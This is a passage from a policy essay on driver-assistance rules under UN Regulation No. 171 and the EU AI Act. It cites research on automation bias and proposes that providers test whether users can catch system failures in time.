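The main international rule for cars that assist with both steering and speed is UN Regulation No. 171, which covers "driver control assistance systems" and entered into force on 22 September 2024 (UNECE, *UN Regulation No 171*, 2024). According to its introduction, drivers "always remain responsible for vehicle control" and must permanently monitor both their surroundings and the system (UNECE, 2024). Explaining the system in a way that leaves a driver thinking otherwise contradicts the basis on which the car was approved. But the regulation governs vehicle approval, so it is addressed to manufacturers, not to the dealers, rental firms and friends who hand over the keys.

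The regulation is also changing. The United Nations (2025) notified governments of amendments, and GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, lists a further proposal from April 2026. The proposal would let cars omit requests to hold the wheel on motorway-like roads at speeds up to 130 km/h, and would add procedures for managing safety once cars are in use. Such reminders did not detectably reduce crashes in Victor and colleagues' experiment, so dropping them may do little harm, but safety would then depend more on drivers understanding when to act.

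The AI Act's articles on instructions, oversight and literacy specify what people should receive or be able to do, but they do not require anyone to show that a particular explanation works. A provider can describe a limit correctly without checking whether readers recognise it when it occurs or remember it two months later. Telling overseers that an aid can fail and that they should check it might well satisfy the duty to keep them aware of automation bias. Bahner and colleagues gave all their students this warning, but most of those who received only the warning overlooked the first fault that occurred without an alarm.

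A stricter rule could require providers to give their instructions to a sample of intended users, stage the failures that the instructions describe, and report how many people stopped the system in time. Repeating the test after two months would show whether users need reminders. Testing would cost more than writing a manual, so it makes most sense for systems whose failures can injure someone and whose supervisor is the last safeguard.
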